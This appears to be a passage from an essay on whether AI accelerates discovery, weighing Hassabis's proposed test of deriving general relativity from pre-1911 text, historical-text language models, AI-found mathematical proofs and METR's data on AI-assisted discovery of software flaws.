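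Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that separates insight from prerequisites more cleanly. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The 1911 cutoff is well chosen because nearly every prerequisite for general relativity was available by then, and the remaining work was mostly thought. The geometry of curved space and the evidence from Mercury's orbit were both decades old. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Patel's version of the test stops at 1700, before any of this was known.

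Einstein spent part of the next four years learning the geometry, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. He also lost about two years because he mistakenly convinced himself in 1913 that equations of the kind he needed could not work, and he gave up that belief only in 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert reached very similar equations within days of him that November. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the theory a few months earlier, so the near tie is poor evidence of how long the theory would have taken without Einstein.

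If a model passed the test, it would show that greater ability can shorten the wait after the prerequisites arrive, but not whether greater ability can do without them, which is the question in Patel's version. The test would also be hard to run fairly. A misdated book or a modern footnote could give the answer away, and so could the wording of the question. For example, asking a model whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time gives it the main idea.

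A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern language model learns from. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a small model on about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1913. DeepSeek's V3 learned from nearly 15 trillion, almost 200 times as many. If a model as small as Zurich's failed to find general relativity, it might be because the model wasn't very good at physics.

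So far, researchers have mostly used such models to imitate the views of people in the past. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a study that comes a little closer to prediction. It used GPT-3, trained only on text from before the Covid pandemic, to predict what Republicans and Democrats would later say about compulsory vaccination, with some success. Partisan arguments are much easier to predict than new physics, but the study shows that older writing can contain a good deal of information about what comes next.

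Guilbeault and colleagues want to extend the idea to discoveries. They would train a model on one period's writing and check whether the next period's breakthroughs lie unusually close to it on a map that places similar ideas near one another. To separate the effects of culture and technical knowledge, they would compare this model with one trained on the writing of a different culture that had the same science. It's hard to think of two cultures that would qualify. The researchers also take simultaneous discoveries as a sign that breakthroughs are predictable, but Price's blindfolded apple pickers often reach for the same apple even though no one can predict which apples they will pick.

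### Overlooked possibilities or a new tool?

The mathematical results have two possible interpretations. One is that people already had the means to make many discoveries they had missed, and AI has started to find them because it searches better. The other is that the discoveries required a new prerequisite, the computing power to train such models, and followed soon after it became available.

The second reading explains the timing well. Nobody could have trained these models in 2016, and several companies began to solve hard problems within months of each other, much as four astronomers saw sunspots soon after the telescope appeared. But the telescope provided new observations, while these models mostly worked from papers that mathematicians had already read. The proofs also didn't come from brute calculation alone, since a few hundred dollars of computing was often enough and experts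 can follow at least some of the arguments. Khanna and colleagues understood theirs well enough to simplify it. Although following a proof is much easier than finding one, the fact that people can follow it suggests that a person could have found it.

Aluminium is a closer comparison than the telescope. The dynamo determined when an aluminium industry could develop, though Hall could make the metal without one. Computing power likewise determined when machines could prove theorems, but many of the theorems themselves didn't depend on it.

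The rule that discoveries come when their prerequisites are in place still holds if AI models count as a prerequisite. But models contribute their ability to reason, and if that ability counts as a prerequisite, we can no longer use the rule to show that greater ability would have made little difference.

Software flaws are another stock of this kind, because each flaw exists as soon as someone writes the faulty code. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examines how fast people are now finding them. AI is credited with finding most of the extra flaws reported in 2026 in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, but only a small part of the increase in Microsoft's products and the Firefox browser. Reports of serious flaws have grown more slowly than reports of minor ones, which suggests that earlier searchers had already found a larger share of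 the serious flaws. The famous mathematical problems don't fit that pattern, because they mattered a great deal to mathematicians and nobody had solved them.

The evidence for a large stock is much better in mathematics than in technology. Mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely, and a computer can check many of the answers. In several of the longest delays in invention, such as those for the two-wheeled vehicle and hot blast, nobody had posed the problem the right way. TasteVal doesn't test the skill of posing problems either, because it gives every model a fixed problem. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite early evidence that scientists who use AI finish established lines of research faster but explore a narrower range of subjects.

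The new theorems have not yet led to new devices. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood their ideas could do many new things, some of them useful. Like other practical uses, these may require parts, factories and trials.

The stock of unsolved problems can also run out. At the pace of the past six months, AI would solve the other 68 of the 100 most-discussed problems in about a year. It will take longer if the easiest ones were solved first, unless the models improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.
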